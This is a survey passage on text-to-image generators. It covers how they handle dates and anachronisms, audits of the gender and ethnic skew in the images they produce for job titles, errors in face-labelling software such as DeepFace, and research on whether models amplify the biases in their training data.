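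Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 of the prompts to spell out the relevant facts as visual instructions. The pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. Among prompts that had only implied the fact, it doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. Some failures therefore occur because the model doesn't apply the right fact, and a more explicit prompt can fix those. But about 59% of the images still failed with the facts spelled out, so the models often can't draw what the prompt describes. The experiment does not separate the two problems cleanly, because the rewritten prompts also contain more instructions to follow.

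Neither benchmark shows much about outdated facts. Textbook knowledge changes slowly, and Yu and colleagues covered time-sensitive subjects in less detail because their most specific category required answers that stay the same. A test on current office-holders would need a new answer key after every election.

### Headphones in the eighteenth century

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, looked for anachronisms, things that do not belong in the period shown. Their prompts combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods from the seventeenth to the twenty-first century, in the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". Three diffusion models each produced ten images per prompt, 30,000 in all.

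To find the errors, the researchers had a language model list possible anachronisms for each prompt and write a yes-or-no question about each one. For music in the eighteenth century, the questions might cover headphones or smartphones. Three vision-language models then answered the questions for every image, and the majority answer was used. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms detected in 20% of its nineteenth-century images and 25% of those set in the 1930s. Examples include a vacuum cleaner in the nineteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

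These rates are approximate because the automatic verdict matched the majority of human raters for 75% of the images in a check on Stable Diffusion 3. The true rate could be well above or below 20%. The method also misses any anachronism that the language model did not generate.

Audio devices and ironing equipment appeared in few images overall, but they appeared in nearly all the images for prompts where the language model had named them as a risk. The activity in a prompt seems to influence the image more than the period does, probably because most captioned photographs of people listening to music are recent and many show headphones.

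The period did affect the style of the pictures. For the seventeenth century, 93% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL looked like engravings, and 88% of those from FLUX.1 looked like paintings. For the 1910s and 1930s, between 73% and 82% of each model's images were black and white. The prompts had not specified these styles. Even when the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealism, 83% of its seventeenth-century images were engravings. The models have evidently learned more about what surviving pictures from a period look like than about which objects people had around them.

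### TempViz

The most thorough test of dates and seasons is TempViz, which Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher (2026), in *TEMPVIZ*, published in January. It has 7,940 prompts, made from 1,985 combinations of a subject and a time, each worded in four ways. They cover five categories:

- **Landscapes** at a given season, date or time of day, always in Europe.
- **Animals** at four ages, from one month to twice the normal lifespan.
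- **Buildings** that no longer stand, on dates before and after their demolition, such as the Berlin Wall in October 1983.
- **Maps** of regions whose borders have moved, such as Europe in 1938.
- **Artworks** in the style that was popular in a given year.

TempViz leaves out people, including presidents and chancellors, to avoid mixing questions about time with questions about stereotypes. Its prompts state or imply the time, so it mostly tests whether a model can apply a date, and only indirectly tests whether the model's knowledge is current.

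Holtermann and colleagues tested five open models released between 2022 and 2024: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and FLUX.1-dev. Two trained annotators rated images for a sample of 500 prompts, judging whether each image was free of visual errors, showed the right subject, and reflected the temporal knowledge correctly. They agreed almost perfectly on the last of these (0.95 out of 1, corrected for chance).

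No model exceeded 75% on the temporal question in any category, including landscapes, where the task was often just to show the right season. All five did worst on maps, for which the paper cites an accuracy of 15%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, had the highest average at 46%, followed by FLUX.1-dev at 38%, though with only about 100 images per model, that gap could be due to chance. FLUX.1-dev had the highest share of images free of visual errors, at 87%. Nothing in the results suggests that two years of progress in image quality had improved how models handle time.

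Some prompts ask for an animal at twice its normal lifespan. The annotators' guidance for these listed words such as "lifeless" and "deceased", so a picture of a very old but living horse could count as wrong. For demolished buildings, the guidance listed rubble and ruins, although many such sites have long since been cleared. These choices probably lower the scores for animals and buildings, but they cannot explain the weak results for landscapes. Models released since 2024 may do better, but the paper does not test them.

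### Software that cannot tell what year it is

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Holtermann and colleagues also checked whether software could replace the annotators. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches its prompt, had almost no correlation with the temporal ratings (−0.03). Another method, which compared a program's caption of the image with the prompt, had a correlation of −0.18, so images with the wrong time tended to score slightly higher. Such a caption may describe a lake correctly but leave out the season.

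Asking a vision-language model directly worked better. The best model, GPT-5 with three worked examples, reached a macro F1 of 72%, compared with 48% for random guessing. Macro F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect images.

GPT-5 made its fewest mistakes when judging maps, apparently because nearly all the maps were wrong and it rejected almost every one. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted only two maps, both wrong, and rejected all five that the annotators had judged correct. Holtermann and colleagues instead suggest that errors in maps are easier to detect.

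Judges do better when they are given the answer. Yu and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, specific questions about each image, along with background facts and hints about where to look. It matched human verdicts on 94.5% of the questions but missed about a fifth of the errors. In a repeat run with the same settings, agreement fell to 91.7% and the judge missed about a quarter of the errors. CLIPScore was again almost useless, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22 across three fields of knowledge.

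Someone has to supply the current answer when checking an image for a stale fact, because a judge model with an old training cutoff may make the same mistake as the generator. Benchmark designers have started to look at the related problem of historical errors. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a general test of image generators, includes a question about whether technology, clothing and architecture suit the period. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests the judges themselves, using historical photographs to which its developers added objects from later periods.

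### Why a stale picture is harder to notice than a stale sentence

Language models go out of date too, but their errors are often explicit claims about the present, such as "The president of the United States is Joe Biden", which a doubtful reader can look up. A picture of Biden at a desk in the Oval Office contains no name or date, so to notice the error, a viewer has to recognise his face, know who the president is now, and know that the picture was supposed to show the current president.

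A picture of last year's bottle is wrong only if the prompt asked for the current one. People usually share pictures without the prompt, and without it a viewer can't tell an outdated picture from a deliberately historical one.

Image generators also have no easy way to express doubt, whereas a language model can add that its information may be out of date. An image generator has to draw some label on a bottle, and it draws an outdated label as sharply as a current one. A single street scene may mix dozens of current and outdated details, and few viewers will check the shape of a phone or the colours of a bus.

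The contrast with text has limits. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests where language models' knowledge ends, warns that they can blend outdated information into an answer without stating it, as when a health recommendation rests on medical knowledge that has recently changed. The reader sees the advice but not the old fact behind it, much like someone looking at an outdated picture. Some wrong pictures, on the other hand, are easy to spot. Almost anyone who knows that a picture is meant to show the 1930s can see that a laptop does not belong in it.

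## Who appears when the prompt names only a job?

Many engineers are men, so a picture of a male engineer is not a mistake in the way that a laptop in a 1930s scene is. Audits of image generators therefore look for occupational skew, an uneven share of genders or ethnic groups among the images generated for a job title.

### How an audit works

A typical audit has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that names a job and nothing else about the person, such as "a photo of a surgeon", and use the same wording for every job.
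2. Generate many images for each job from different seeds.
3. Label the perceived gender of the person in each image, and often the ethnic group, by eye or with software.
4. Compare the shares with a reference, such as an even split or the workforce.

Small changes in a prompt's wording affect the images. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested 151 jobs on five models. All five came closer to an even gender split when the prompt described the work ("a person who manages finances for others as a profession") or asked for a group than when it gave the job title. In German, the ordinary word for an accountant, *Buchhalter*, is also the masculine form. When prompts used German titles of this kind, over 80% of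 the faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 were male.

The number of images limits the precision. If a share $p$ of $n$ images shows men, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a job near an even split, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 images and 22 with 20. The choice of reference is more contentious than the number of images, because the same images can lead to different conclusions depending on whether they are compared with the workforce, the training data or an even split.

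Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) published one of the first audits, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They generated 100 faces for each of ten jobs with an early version of Stable Diffusion. For each gender and racial group, they averaged CLIP's vectors for photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, then gave each generated face the label of the closest average. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were labelled as women, and 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of US developers. The method is crude because it forces every face into one of two genders and three racial groups, and because it relies on CLIP, which may associate a nurse's uniform with women.

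*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) audited about 150 jobs and also found that men and white people dominated the images. It compared how the images changed when the prompt named different genders and ethnic groups with how they changed when it named different jobs. It used this comparison instead of labelling each figure because a generated figure has no gender or ethnicity of its own. Most later audits have gone back to labels, which are easier to count but introduce errors.

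### When the software mistakes women for men

Labelling thousands of images by eye is slow, so large audits use face-analysis programs such as DeepFace and FairFace. Researchers can test these programs by naming the gender in the prompt and checking whether the program's label agrees. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, a study of attractiveness. They generated 200 plain portraits for each combination of gender and race (Asian, Black or White) and ran three programs on them. The table gives the share each program labelled correctly.

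| Program | Women, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Men, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Women, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Men, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 76.5% | 100% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

DeepFace almost never labelled a man as a woman, but it labelled about half of the women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 as men. It labelled only a third of the Black women correctly. FairFace labelled 97% of the same women correctly, so the images did not cause the errors.

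DeepFace did better in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which tested 1,832 faces generated by two newer models. It labelled gender correctly for 93% of them, while FairFace and CLIP both exceeded 99%. The 93% combines men and women, so the error rate could still be higher for women. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) also identified DeepFace as the main reason its automatic labels differed from human ones. A model that answers questions about images did even worse in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), where its labels for pictures of two people had almost no agreement with human labels.

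One-sided errors distort an audit in a predictable direction. Let $f$ be the true share of women in the images, $s_w$ the share of women the program labels correctly and $s_m$ the same for men. The audit will then report a share of women equal to

$$\hat f = f\,s_w + (1-f)(1-s_m)$$

DeepFace mislabels so many women in Stable Diffusion 2.1 images that it would classify as male 74% of a set split evenly between men and women, and 49% of a set containing only women.

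### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran the most direct test of whether newer versions are less skewed. They chose ten jobs that men have historically dominated, such as pilot and judge, and ten that women have, such as nurse and librarian. For each job, they used five wordings with 20 seeds each on four versions of Stable Diffusion. This produced 100 images per job per version, or 8,000 in all. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the images as men.

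The table compares the versions. The third column shows how far the share of women fell below the share in US labour statistics for 2023, averaged over the 20 jobs. The last column shows how far the share of women was from 50%, in either direction, averaged over the same jobs.

| Version | Labelled as men | Shortfall of women against the workforce | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
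| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 29.1 points |

Some individual jobs had far larger gaps. Women are 82% of US social workers but only about 20% of those generated by three of the versions. Women are 48% of US scientists but between 1% and 18% of the generated ones, depending on the version. A few of the reference figures are rough. For instance, "cleaner" covers both janitors, who are about 29% women in the US, and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%.

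The male share peaked with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which many people still use, and fell with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest version. The fall was almost entirely in the historically female jobs, where the share of men dropped from 65.5% to 45.2%. In the historically male jobs, the published totals imply that it hardly moved, from 96.5% to 95%, and pilots were 98% male, more than in any earlier version. As a result, the newest version's average distance from an even split is no better than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

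All of these figures depend on DeepFace, which appears to have made many mistakes. DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, but when Vandewiele and colleagues labelled 500 SDXL nurses by eye, every one was a woman. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) also found only women among SDXL's nurses. The most likely explanation is that DeepFace mistook about 40% of the women for men.

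If it did so throughout, the study's most surprising result would disappear. Gupta and Brown report that 57.6% of the people in historically female jobs were men, which they describe as a reversal of the usual stereotype. With 40% of women mislabelled as men, the true share of men would be about 29%, which fits the stereotype.

The trend across versions is also in doubt, because DeepFace recognised women far more often in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in those from 2.1 in the test by Doh and colleagues. If we apply those two error rates to Gupta and Brown's counts, the share of men rises from 56% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This correction is only an illustration, since the error rates come from other images and a slightly different version, but the apparent improvement could come entirely from changes in DeepFace's accuracy.

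Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace against 50 images that one of them labelled by eye, and the labels matched on 48. If DeepFace had missed 40% of the women in every job, we would expect about eight mismatches instead of two, so the error was probably smaller for some other jobs. But the sample had less than one image for each of the 80 combinations of job and version, and nobody repeated the check. Gupta and Brown had also set DeepFace to return a label even when it could not find a face.

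Another problem is that all four versions ran at 512 by 512 pixels, which suits the older ones but not SDXL, whose native size is 1,024 by 1,024. SDXL's faces may have been less clear at a quarter of the intended pixels, which may partly explain the 81% peak.

The results for the most male jobs are much more reliable. DeepFace classified between 94% and 100% of the firefighters as men, and 97% to 100% of the programmers and construction workers. Even if it had missed half the women, at least 88% of the people in each of these jobs would still be men. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), a larger audit of SDXL, reports similar results from 10,000 images for each job. Men made up 90% of the images in 16 jobs, including doctor and professor, while nurses were mostly women.

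Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. Across the five wordings, the standard deviation of a job's male share averaged 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each wording had only 20 images per job, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job near an even split. Chance may also explain why the historically female jobs seemed more sensitive, since more of them were close to an even split.

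A small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 used 20 images for each of five jobs. All the construction workers were men, as were 80% of the programmers and 70% of the firefighters. The margins of error, around 20 points, are too wide to rank GPT-image-1 reliably against the open models.

### Hospital jobs, labelled by eye

Vandewiele and colleagues avoided the software problem by labelling 15,000 images themselves. They tested six models that anyone can download and run. Five were among the best-ranked of their kind when the study appeared in October 2025, and the sixth, SDXL, was an older comparison. Each model drew people in five hospital jobs. The prompts asked for "a portrait", or for an "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" one, with 100 images for each combination of model, job and prompt wording. They report that the labelling was easy because the models drew strongly gendered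 people and no androgynous ones. They replaced 68 images that showed either nobody or both a man and a woman.

The table gives the percentage of men, averaged over the five kinds of portrait.

| Model | Nurse | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0 | 100 | 93 | 85 | 100 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 0 | 100 | 96 | 43 | 93 |
| Qwen-Image | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
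| FLUX.1-dev | 0 | 23 | 73 | 17 | 9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0 | 92 | 92 | 85 | 67 |
| SDXL | 0 | 97 | 93 | 82 | 63 |

(Two averages, for HiDream's cardiologists and Stable Diffusion 3.5's directors, are one to three points higher than the published ranges allow.)

The models drew 3,000 nurses, and none were men. Five of the models nearly always drew surgeons as men, but 77% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons were women, as were most of its directors and paramedics. This lean towards women is probably real, because Klassert and colleagues, using FairFace and a much longer list of jobs, also found that FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men overall. But a model that favours women in general can still follow the stereotype for a particular job, as FLUX.1-dev did by drawing no male nurses.

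The adjective before "portrait" sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. FLUX.1-dev's surgeons were 5% men in "beautiful" portraits and 67% men in "corporate" ones. HiDream's hospital directors were 72% men with no adjective and 15% men with "beautiful". They therefore look more balanced in the table, where they average 43% men, than they are with a plain prompt. The adjectives barely changed Qwen-Image's results, except that "beautiful" lowered the share of men among its paramedics from 100% to 67%. No adjective produced a male nurse in any model.

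DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI product, skewed the opposite way. Hammad and Sowah generated 50 images for each of 30 jobs. Women were the majority in 28 of the jobs and made up 82% of surgeons and 78% of CEOs. In the same study, 98% of SDXL's surgeons were men. The two systems are not directly comparable because OpenAI's software rewrote DALL·E 3's prompts before the image model received them. For example, it turned "A Doctor" into a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic.

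### The default person

Some products lean strongly towards one gender even when the prompt names no job. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial generators in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. These may not be diffusion models, and both now have successors. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each product generated 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200.

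Women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images and 29.4% of those in GPT's. Gemini drew mostly women for all four prompts, while GPT's results depended on the word. Men made up 99% of its "human beings", compared with 27.5% of the people it drew for "someone".

Balestri also used DeepFace, which tends to mistake women for men, so Gemini's true share of women could be higher than 93.7%, and GPT's share of men may be an overestimate. The experiment cannot show how either product draws a surgeon or a nurse, because a job title might strengthen or reverse the default. It does suggest that a skew for one job is hard to interpret without knowing whom the product draws when no job is given.

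### Ethnicity

Both products drew almost only white people. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of Balestri's images as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black. Balestri also measured skin colour directly, after correcting for lighting, and found a difference between the products that was not visible in the race labels. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), about nine in ten of GPT's people were type I or II. When the prompt was "a person", 71% of Gemini's were type III or IV. Make-up and warm lighting may explain part of this difference, because Gemini drew mostly women and the generators often gave women blush. DeepFace may also have labelled some people as white whom a human viewer would have put in another group, or in none.

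Prompts that name jobs produce a wider range of people, though white faces still dominate. Klassert and colleagues used FairFace to sort faces into four groups. With English prompts, the share of white faces was:

- 43% for DALL·E 3
- 68% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium
- 70% for Midjourney v6.1
- 87% for FLUX.1-dev
- 91% for Playground v2.5

DALL·E 3's figure is probably lower partly because its rewriter adds ethnic descriptions such as "South Asian" to prompts. Prompting Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in German raised the share of white people in its images to 97%, perhaps because web pictures with German captions more often show white people.

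Gupta and Brown report 59% white across their four versions, rising slightly from 56.7% in the oldest to 62% in the newest. We can't compare this with the figures from Klassert and colleagues, since DeepFace sorts people into six groups instead of four. In a four-group count, anyone DeepFace labels Latino or Middle Eastern has to go into another group or be left out.

Any link between ethnicity and a job's status is less clear than the pattern for gender. Across Klassert and colleagues' six broad job categories, the white share varied only from 73% in service and hospitality to 79% in construction and maintenance. In Gupta and Brown's data, the white share was somewhat higher for historically female jobs than for historically male ones, mainly because DeepFace labelled more engineers, programmers and scientists as Asian.

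Individual jobs show larger differences. In the large SDXL audit, white was the most common label in 21 of 25 jobs, but janitors were mostly Black and garbage collectors mostly Middle Eastern. Bianchi and colleagues found that most of their generated chefs were white and most of their generated cooks were not, although in the US cooks are more likely than chefs to be white. Averaging jobs into broad categories can hide such contrasts. However, the labels are weaker evidence for race than for gender. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* found DeepFace 88% accurate on race with only four groups, and left out Middle Eastern and Latino because programs often confuse them with other groups.

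### Clothes, tools and settings

Naming a job in a prompt also adds a uniform, equipment and a workplace to the image. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to these when the prompt places the worker somewhere else. For each of 92 jobs, they wrote prompts that named only the job, prompts that added a suitable place or activity, and prompts that added an unrelated one. A doctor, for example, might appear with no setting, in a clinic or in a supermarket. Four models (FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) generated 66,240 images from these prompts. A vision-language model then described each image under 30 headings, including gender, clothing, objects, mood and camera angle. On a sample of 1,200 images, its descriptions agreed well with those of three human annotators (0.82 out of 1, corrected for chance).

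To measure how uniform the images were under each heading, the researchers defined a score called Bias Intensity:

$$\text{BI} = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of images with label $y$, such as "female", $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the labels. The score is 0 when every label is equally common and 1 when all the images have the same label. It rises slowly at first, so a noticeable skew can still score low. With two labels, a 70:30 split scores only 0.12, and a 90:10 split scores 0.53.

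If the models adapted the worker to the scene, an unrelated setting should make the pictures of a job less uniform. When the researchers calculated the score for each job separately and averaged the results, it fell only slightly, from 0.724 to 0.694. When they pooled all 92 jobs, the average score rose from 0.452 to 0.499. This rise does not mean that the stereotypes became stronger, because the unrelated scenes made different jobs look more like each other. For example, if librarians always appear among bookshelves and welders in workshops, moving both to a park makes the whole collection more uniform, even if the pictures of librarians are no more alike than before.

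Mood, weather and framing changed most with the scene. Gender changed least among the examples Kolli and colleagues list. Across all three kinds of prompt, at least 97% of carpenters were men and at least 98% of dancers were women in every model. Every model, including SDXL, showed nurses as women in 99% of images. This is further evidence against DeepFace's count of male nurses. Because the researchers picked these examples to illustrate persistence, these jobs do not represent the average job.

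Clothes and tools typical of the job often appeared too. "Apron" made up between 31% and 33% of the labels for bakers in every model, and its share changed by less than five points between a bare prompt, a suitable scene and an unrelated one. Gloves for welders were similarly stable. These shares look low for such typical items, and so many are close to a third that the software may have divided the count among several items in each image. The small change between scenes is therefore more informative than the shares themselves. Other items varied more between scenes. The share of doctors' coats varied by 12 points in Stable Diffusion 3.5, as did that of surgeons' scrubs in FLUX.1.

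Kolli and colleagues also report that 93% of the links between a job and a label did not change significantly when they reworded the prompt. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the average label appeared in only about 1% of the images, and a label that rare has little room to change.

Bias Intensity scores a welder's gloves and a carpenter's gender in the same way, as Kolli and colleagues acknowledge. Gloves are part of a welder's work, so they help a viewer recognise the job, although they make less sense on a welder in a laundromat. A carpenter does not have to be a man, but a user who asks for a carpenter in a park can get the park and will still almost always get a man.

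## Do the models copy the workforce, copy their training data, or exaggerate them?

Bias amplification means that the skew in a model's output is larger than the skew in a reference, so the term is meaningless without a stated reference. In a hypothetical job, women make up 40% of the workforce, 25% of the people in training pictures whose captions mention the job, and 15% of the people model A generates for it. Model B, trained on the same data, generates 30% women.

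| Reference | Women in the reference | Model A (15% women) | Model B (30% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 35 points below | 20 points below |
| Workforce | 40% | 25 points below | 10 points below |
| Training pictures | 25% | 10 points below | 5 points above |

Model A shows fewer women than every reference, by 10 to 35 points. Model B shows fewer women than the workforce but more than its training data, so researchers could correctly report that it either amplifies or reduces the skew, depending on which reference they use. Comparing the references also helps locate the cause. Of the 25 points between model A and the workforce, 15 were already missing from the training pictures, and the other 10 arose in training or generation.

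Real audits have the same problem. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias in Generative AI* that Black people made up 9% of the job portraits from Midjourney, 5% of those from Stable Diffusion and 2% of those from DALL·E 2. All three figures are below the 12.6% in the US workforce. The researchers also compared the portraits with Google data, in which the share was 5.4%. Midjourney's figure is above that share, and Stable Diffusion's is about level with it.

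Researchers also disagree about how to score a job whose majority gender is different in the model's pictures, such as one that mostly women do but the model mostly draws as men. Gupta and Brown subtract the workforce's share of women from the model's, so social workers (mostly women in the US, but mostly men in pictures from three model versions) have one of the largest gaps. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, check whether the majority's share has grown or shrunk. By that rule, the same result for social workers would count as reduced bias.

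### The amplification paradox

Models are trained to match their data, so it is puzzling that their output should be more skewed than the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar studied this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and 62 jobs. For each job, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a CEO". For the training data, they searched the English captions of LAION-5B for each job title and sampled 500 pictures. They used CLIP to label perceived gender in both sets. On 200 pictures checked by seven human raters, CLIP's labels matched the majority 98% of the time.

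With $G$ as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ as the percentage in the training pictures, they defined amplification as

$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

For model A above, this gives 35 − 25 = 10 points. The formula fails when a job is mostly women in the training pictures and mostly men in the output, or the reverse. Dentists were 58.6% women in the training pictures and 41.4% in the output for the first prompt, so the formula gives zero despite a shift of 17 points. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out such jobs. For the first prompt, this removed 14 of the 62 jobs, including surgeons, who went from 30% women in the training pictures to 83% in the output.

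For the remaining jobs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 at first seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data considerably. Women made up 15% of the CEOs in the training pictures and between 2% and 12% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt. Their share of engineers fell from 21% to less than 3%, whichever prompt was used. The average amplification was 12.57 points.

But about 60% of the captions contain an explicit sign of gender, such as "female", "his" or a first name, while the prompts contain none. People also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions indicated gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. Removing the pictures with these captions would lower women's share of the mechanics from 17.6% to about 9%. The 9% figure is the fairer reference because a plain prompt for a mechanic resembles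 the remaining captions.

Captions and prompts can also differ in meaning. Captions with "president" often refer to the head of a company or a sports club, but the prompt usually produced images of a national leader. To reduce these differences, the researchers used a language model to convert captions and prompts into vectors, then selected the 500 captions per job that were closest to each prompt. The table shows that average amplification fell as the captions being compared became more similar to the prompts.

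| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Only captions without signs of gender | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Closest captions, without signs of gender | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

A last test on version 1.4 used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. For captions that don't indicate gender, it was 2.05 points. The second figure is more informative, because a caption that mentions a "female mechanic" already specifies the gender to depict.

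Matching therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder varies with the prompt's wording, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Matching may remove some real amplification too. If the language model places the prompt for an engineer closer to captions about male engineers, the selected captions will contain too few women, and the image model will look more faithful to its training data than it is. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

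The small gap in the last test also doesn't rule out exaggeration for individual prompts. Suppose half the captions for a job suggest a man with 70% probability and the other half suggest a woman with 70% probability. If guidance raises both probabilities to 95%, each prompt's output becomes more uniform, but the overall split stays even.

Whatever the explanation, nearly all the pictures for the prompt "a photo of an engineer" show men, but the remedy depends on it. If the skew comes from the plain captions, developers can rewrite them to resemble the prompts people use, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

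### Separating the possible causes

Later experiments changed one part of the process at a time. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) called the evidence on amplification inconclusive. They trained diffusion models on celebrity faces and fashion photographs, without captions or guidance, and used the same classifier to label the real and generated pictures. For clear-cut attributes, the share of pictures with a given attribute differed between the real and generated sets by an average of 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for fashion. For attributes on a spectrum, the average differences were at least 3.25 and 4.73 points, partly because small changes push many borderline pictures across the classifier's dividing line.

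These results suggest that the denoising network, without text or guidance, mostly copies the shares in its data. However, the averages include changes in both directions, so they measure how far the shares moved, not how much the majority gained. Hakemi, Hassan and Akhtar (2025) report in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* that networks with more layers produce majority groups more often. A deeper network produced non-blond men or blond women from the same seeds that produced blond men in a shallow one. Zhang and colleagues found larger changes in a smaller network, but they varied its width, not its depth, so both results can be right.

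The text encoder can add a skew of its own, which Seshadri and colleagues could not separate from the rest because CLIP's training data are not public. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, isolated it by training a model on gender-balanced pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, while keeping text vectors that placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The model drew nurses mostly as women and philosophers mostly as men, while "person" produced roughly equal numbers of each. This model clearly amplified gender skew relative to its training pictures, which had none.

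They also proved that if the vectors for "nurse" and "woman nurse" are close enough, and the network responds smoothly to changes in the vectors, the pictures from the two prompts must be nearly the same. The required closeness is extreme, as they note, so the experiment is better evidence about real models.

Roos and colleagues found that their small models could exaggerate or soften a skew depending on guidance and the number of steps. They point out that this makes it unclear which output represents what the model has learned. They suggest using a very large number of steps, which follows the denoising equations most closely. Most users choose settings for speed and appearance, so an audit of what people see would need to use those settings instead.

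The training data are also hard to measure. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the collection, retrieved 464,161 images and found 79,902 usable faces. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as men, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% as men. That difference is nearly as large as the amplification Seshadri and colleagues first measured. Using one classifier for both the training pictures and the output, as they did, cancels some of the error. An audit that compares the output with workforce statistics can't cancel error this way, because those statistics don't come from a classifier.

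### US, German and Finnish workers

A model can copy a pattern in the workforce and still exaggerate it. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared the share of women in generated pictures of 43 jobs with US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, so jobs with more women generally had more women in the pictures. But a correlation can stay high even when a model pushes most jobs towards all men or all women. Only eight jobs for DALL·E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion came within 5 percentage points of the real share.

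Girrbach and colleagues made a larger comparison using newer models, 365 US jobs and up to 200 pictures per job. The table, calculated from their totals, shows how often each model increased the share of the gender that already had the majority.

| Model | Jobs with a male majority | Jobs with a female majority |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 86% | 61% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
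| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models usually made male-majority jobs more male, but the results for female-majority jobs were mixed. This fits a general lean towards men in addition to the stereotypes for each job. The count treats a change of one point the same as a change of 40, so it measures how common exaggeration is, not how severe.

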